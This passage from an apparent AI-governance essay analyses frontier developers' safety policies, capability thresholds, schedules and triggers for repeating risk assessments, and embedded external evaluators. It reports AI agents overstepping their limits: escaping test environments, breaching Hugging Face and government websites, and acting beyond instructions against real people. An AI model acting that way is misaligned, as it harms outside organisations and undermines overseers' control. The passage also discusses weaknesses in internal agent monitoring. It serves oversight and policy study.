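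A July 2026 change to the threshold excludes the case in which AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI brought it back to that pace, AI would have doubled the rate of progress. The threshold would still not be met, because overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of a process in which AI improves itself at an increasing rate, and admits that this has been hard to define.

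On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording of Anthropic's share prospectus changed. In October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, eight days before the determination, it added that this had already occurred. The day before the determination, it published a system card stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The system card and the determination are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's future progress.

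There is a good argument for counting forecasts, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend will respond late. The measurements were also far too close to the threshold to base a decision on, given how widely estimates of AI's effect on research vary. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

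Outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw more of the evidence, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing on forecasts for future models. A company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks and a commercial reason to appear ahead of its rivals, so readers can't tell from the statement alone how strong the evidence is.

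The phrase "observe or expect" also allows Anthropic to act on a forecast, but the rule doesn't require the company to publish one by any set date. A company that made no forecasts could comply by waiting until it observed the doubling.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, thorough logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better testing of its safeguards, but it doesn't automatically stop training. Anthropic promises to delay development only in particular circumstances, such as when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

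The new determination also exposes a gap in the rules on external review. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research, but Anthropic met the threshold because of a trend and hasn't named any model that crosses it. An assessor should ask which model the company considers the first to trigger the duty.

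### Flexible policies and firm promises

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't commit to following alone.

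Anthropic defends this as a response to competition. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. It also argues that nobody can specify far in advance which tests will show that a threshold has been crossed, or which safeguards will then be enough, so it prefers to require a strong argument for safety rather than a fixed list of controls.

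Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and accepts much of the responsibility for the change. He thinks some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work, and regrets that people could easily read the policy as a promise to pause unilaterally.

Critics reply that Anthropic's own staff encouraged that reading. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls that employees, in almost every conversation about the policy, described it as an explicit commitment and asked to be held to it. The commenter makes an exception for Karnofsky, but another disagrees, citing Karnofsky's earlier writing in favour of "if-then commitments". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) is surprised that Anthropic isn't trying harder to meet the standards it recommends for everyone.

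The same criticism applies to OpenAI. In July, Fortune reported that safety experts said the company might already have passed its own red lines. The next month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, although it had also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. A company that revises a threshold just as its models reach it may have learned something new or found the old rule inconvenient. Outsiders can more easily tell which if the company has already published a forecast of when it expects to reach the threshold.

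The critics are right that a promise loses much of its value if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. But the old promise was weaker than it looked. To stop before reaching a dangerous level, a company has to know how far away that level is, and the early policy relied on a safety buffer for this. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It had used observations and rough predictions because its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future. The policy has since moved further towards written arguments about risk, but those predictions are still needed.

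### Calls for legislated testing

Competition is a reason for weak voluntary promises, but also a reason for laws that bind every company. Anthropic's chief executive made that case in an essay on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for legislation:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's
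- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- control over the pace at which the most advanced AI develops

Amodei notes that Anthropic has long supported risk-assessment requirements for commercially released models. The proposals on evaluators and speed would apply earlier, while a model exists only inside the company. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to have a policy on the pace of development by mid-January.

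The company making these proposals would have to obey the resulting law, and would benefit if the law also slowed its rivals. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it is a reason to look at who would set the thresholds and who could see the evidence. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but may move when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

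Lawmakers could require developers to forecast a model's abilities without creating a new procedure. The EU already requires developers to notify the regulator when they learn that a training run will pass the compute threshold, which can be before the run begins. Lawmakers could require the notice to include forecasts for named dangerous abilities, with error ranges, and "unknown" for any ability the developer has no method to forecast. The regulator could keep the forecasts confidential until the model's release and then compare them with the test results. After a few models, it would know which companies' forecasts to take seriously.

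## Deciding when to repeat the assessment

A developer that files forecasts before a training run will usually change its plans before the run is over. It may add data, try a new reinforcement-learning method or give the model more tools, and any of these can make the forecasts wrong. The assessment therefore needs trigger points, which are events or measurements that require the developer to repeat it. The developer should choose them before training, because every repeat takes time and a team in the middle of a run can nearly always find a reason to wait.

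### Possible trigger points

| Trigger point | In its favour | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple of the compute used for the last assessed model | The developer can schedule it before training | Gains from tools and better prompts |
| A checkpoint partway through the run | Evaluators test the actual model | Abilities that appear only after post-training |
| A loss level | It takes little effort to measure and comes sooner when pretraining speeds up | Gains from reinforcement learning, which barely change the loss |
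| A date | Outsiders can check it, and it catches small changes that add up | Anything that happens between dates |
| A new post-training method or tool | New abilities often come from these | Many small improvements that nobody counts as new |
| The start of internal deployment | It is the last chance to test before staff use the model | Harm during training and testing |
| An incident | It is evidence from the real world | Harm that has already happened, or that nobody has noticed |
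| Evidence against an assumption in the assessment | It covers surprises of any kind | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |

A developer that schedules assessments by loss rather than by date will repeat them more often when progress is faster. Suppose it repeats its assessment whenever its best model's loss falls by another 0.02. That would be about every 11 months at the rate METR measured for OpenAI's models until early 2026, and about every seven weeks at the faster rate since then. But a loss trigger would have missed all the progress DeepSeek made in early 2025 by improving one pretrained model, so the developer also needs a trigger for post-training.

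Most triggers require the developer to repeat only part of the assessment. After adding a new tool, the developer should retest the abilities that the tool could improve. If a model gets out of a test environment, the developer should recheck every entry that assumes the environment is secure, including entries for other models.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the industry body's members time their tests by when a model's abilities could cause harm. A model's ability to help unskilled criminals becomes a serious risk mainly once many people have access to the model, so developers can test for it closer to release. They need to test earlier for an ability to act autonomously, deceive evaluators or help a sophisticated adversary, because these abilities can cause harm before release. The Forum also recommends earlier and more thorough tests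 for a model likely to be far ahead of its predecessors.

During training, some members of the Frontier Model Forum watch leading indicators, which are quick measurements such as the loss and automated benchmark scores. A sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models, including an unexpectedly low score, is a reason to investigate. The Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict real-world abilities from benchmark gains, so leading indicators can help a developer decide when to run a full test but can't replace one.

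### Fixed intervals in early company policies

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required them every three months, to detect gains from fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

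The length of a fourfold interval depends on the pace of progress. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a test is due every 7.6 months, or every 3.8 months at twice that pace.

Neither Anthropic's current policy, which uses Risk Reports, nor Google DeepMind's, which uses alert thresholds, relies on a fixed multiple. Both policies suit a period when much of the progress comes after pretraining. But they leave more to the company's judgement, and an outsider can't easily tell when a test is overdue.

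### Working out an interval

The right interval between assessments depends on how fast the score rises and how large the safety buffer is. The safety buffer is the gap between the score at which the developer starts preparing safeguards and the score at which it needs them.

longest interval = 10^(b/s)

- The interval is a multiple of compute.
- b is the safety buffer in points.
- s is the number of points the score rises for every tenfold increase in compute.

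Suppose a developer needs safeguards once a model scores 50% on a test of network attacks, and starts preparing them at 44%, which leaves a buffer of 6 points. If the score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a model just below 44% would reach 50% with about four times the compute (10^0.6). The developer should therefore test at least once per fourfold increase in compute. Google DeepMind's interval, a sixfold increase, would need a buffer of 7.8 points on the same test.

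Suppose the last assessed model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the new one will take 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days at a steady rate. The run passes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on day 40, when the first test is due. The next would be due at 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is beyond the end of the run, so the developer tests the finished model instead. On day 40, the developer should fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it. Otherwise, the partly trained model may do badly only because it can't yet follow them.

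### What defeats the schedule

This calculation assumes that the developer gets the results and prepares the safeguards instantly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with earlier models can take days. Checking whether a model removes the main obstacles to an attack can take a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the results show that a realistic simulation is needed. The model keeps improving in the meantime unless the developer stops training.

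If the test on day 40 takes two weeks and the safeguards take another six, they will be ready on day 96. By then the run has used 2.4 times as much compute as on day 40, which adds 3.8 points to the score. The measured score may also be wrong by a couple of points. The buffer has to cover all of this, and it has to be much larger if the score rises twice as fast as expected:

| What the buffer has to cover | 10 points per tenfold compute | 20 points per tenfold compute |
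|---|---|---|
| Fourfold growth between tests | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Eight weeks of further training | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Error in the measured score | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total buffer | 11.8 | 21.6 |

The developer would have to start preparing when the score reached about 38% on the slower trend, or 28% on the faster one. If the score rose twice as fast and the developer kept the original 6-point buffer, it would have to test at every doubling of compute, even before allowing for delays and errors.

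With a buffer as large as 11.8 points, the developer might start preparing safeguards too early, when the model would still need 15 times as much compute before it required them. The developer could use a smaller buffer if it stopped training during tests or built the safeguards beforehand.

No reasonable buffer protects against a sudden jump. Suppose models score 25%, the level of guessing, at one test and 60% at the next. To get a warning from the first test, the developer would need a buffer of 25 points below the 50% threshold, which would set off the alarm for every model that scores no better than guessing. Testing four times as often, at every 1.4-fold increase in compute, would shorten the time a model could spend above 50% unnoticed, but it still might not give any warning beforehand. For an ability like this, the developer needs a partial score that rises earlier, or safeguards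 that are ready before the run begins.

### Which triggers would have worked in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several companies discovered that their assumptions about unreleased models were wrong:

| Date | What OpenAI knew | Most useful trigger |
|---|---|---|
| July | It had underestimated a model and was not monitoring it | Start of internal use, including tests |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that its Astra model had reached a critical level of skill in cyberattacks | A test during development |
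| 18 August | It wanted more evidence of good behaviour before its largest reinforcement-learning run | Start of a new stage of training |
| Late September | Agents had gone beyond their instructions during the summer | An incident, counted from its discovery |

A fixed date would have been the least useful trigger for repeating the assessment. A company that held a quarterly review on 1 July would not have held the next until 1 October, after all of these events.

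The July case began with internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got out of the test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI company, without being told to target it. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Pachocki explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do.

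OpenAI's precautions therefore depended on an underestimate of the model's ability. Repeating the assessment at the start of internal deployment would have helped only if OpenAI had counted tests as internal deployment. Even then, evaluators have to decide how carefully to run a dangerous test before they know its result, so they have to plan for the highest ability in the forecast range.

OpenAI discovered Astra's abilities in time to act before release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, reported large gains in programming and cybersecurity in tests from the previous few days. The night before publication, OpenAI had decided it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its highest level. OpenAI gave no compute figure, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule to retest after a fourfold or sixfold increase in compute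 would have prompted a test sooner. But OpenAI had already rated earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol at High, the level just below Critical, so an assessment of Astra before training should have included an entry for Critical.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at the Critical level even for a model that the company never plans to release. Before it had confirmed that Astra was at that level, OpenAI paused any work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

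OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. An assessor could ask any developer to delay a large run in a similar way, and to write down in advance which results would allow it to start. OpenAI did not publish a list of such results.

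In September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that it was reviewing incidents from the summer. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

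The government-website incidents came to light weeks or months after they happened. If incidents trigger a repeat assessment, those reported by outsiders should therefore count too. For example, Transluce, an independent evaluator, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

Other companies besides OpenAI had such incidents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and one involving a Meta model. Mistakes in setting up the test environments had given the models internet access. Anthropic at first failed to detect incidents of this kind.

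In these cases, the assumption that a model under test could not reach real systems was wrong. A company that had written this assumption down could have treated the Hugging Face breach as evidence against it and checked its own tests at once. The check would not have prevented earlier incidents, but it might have revealed them sooner.

### How early to test

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues against treating release as the main time to test, because before then a model could be stolen, be misused by staff or pursue goals nobody intended. METR adds that training a model is harder to undo than deploying it. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by switching off the service, but someone can still steal the weights.

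METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use. It still considers tests before release necessary. Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

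The AI Security Institute (AISI) has reached a similar view. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) described "risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", and warned that progress had outpaced several practices for managing them. The institute wants to help industry develop better practices rather than impose requirements.

In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most of its work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer whose schedule relied on those tests would have had to wait or find another evaluator. Developers should name a substitute evaluator in the assessment, or state there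 that training will stop if no one can run the test.

Early tests can also be misleading. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing during training still poses technical problems that need more research. A weak result from an early checkpoint is little guide to the finished model, so it can't justify skipping a later test. A strong result is more useful because the finished model will probably be at least as capable.

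### The cost of stopping and checking

OpenAI reported that its new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation being monitored. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company also says pausing puts it at a disadvantage to competitors, which is one reason it wants shared rules.

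A developer can compare the cost of a delay with the harm it might prevent. A two-week stop at $2 million a day would cost $28 million. When the possible loss is $1 billion, that stop is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the loss by more than 2.8 percentage points. A stop may cost less if the chips can do other work, such as training smaller models. Most tests don't require a stop, as long as the buffer is large enough to cover the training that continues during them.

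Not every company accepts that such pauses are necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. Better safeguards are a reason to pause less often, but Anthropic's own models had entered outside systems during tests. An assessor should therefore ask what evidence would change the company's mind, and whether anyone outside the company would see it.

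### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders would see more of that evidence through embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee. In a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, Charnock and colleagues recommend that this assessment be continuous. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would publish a detailed report at least quarterly and investigate separately after a serious incident or a major change.

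Two short trials suggest this can work. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR considered one of them very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Evaluators already inside the company might have resolved these access problems beforehand.

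Continuous access would also help with triggers that depend on the company's honesty or attention. An embedded evaluator could notice that a team had adopted a new training method, or that staff had begun using a model before its test was complete. A single three-week visit covers about 6% of a year, so it would miss most such changes.

Companies worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets or find problems that expose them to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access, confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners are similarly barred for one year from paid work for banks they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues also mention contract clauses that would let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. Such clauses would make companies more willing to take part, but would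 also let them leave just when a finding should trigger a new assessment.

As long as participation is voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on legal and reputational risks that its rivals can avoid. Few organisations are qualified to do the work, and evaluators inside one company have less time for tests elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Two trials can't establish that for a permanent arrangement, but their results justify longer trials. The chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators.

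Even a permanent team could not retest every ability each day, so it would still need trigger points to decide what to examine. For the 100-day run, a developer could write this schedule into its assessment:

1. Throughout the run, compare the loss and automated scores with the forecasts. Investigate any result outside the forecast range, whether high or low.
2. On day 40, test a fine-tuned copy of the checkpoint for dangerous abilities.
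3. Test again before reinforcement learning starts, and after any major change in methods or tools.
4. Complete the tests before staff outside the evaluation team use the model.
5. Three months after the last full assessment, repeat it if no other trigger has required one.
6. After an incident at any company, check at once whether it contradicts an assumption in the assessment.

The team training the model shouldn't decide alone whether a trigger has occurred. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers already keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build models. If the developer decides not to repeat the assessment after a trigger, it should record the reason and the person responsible, so an auditor can later check the decision against what the model did.
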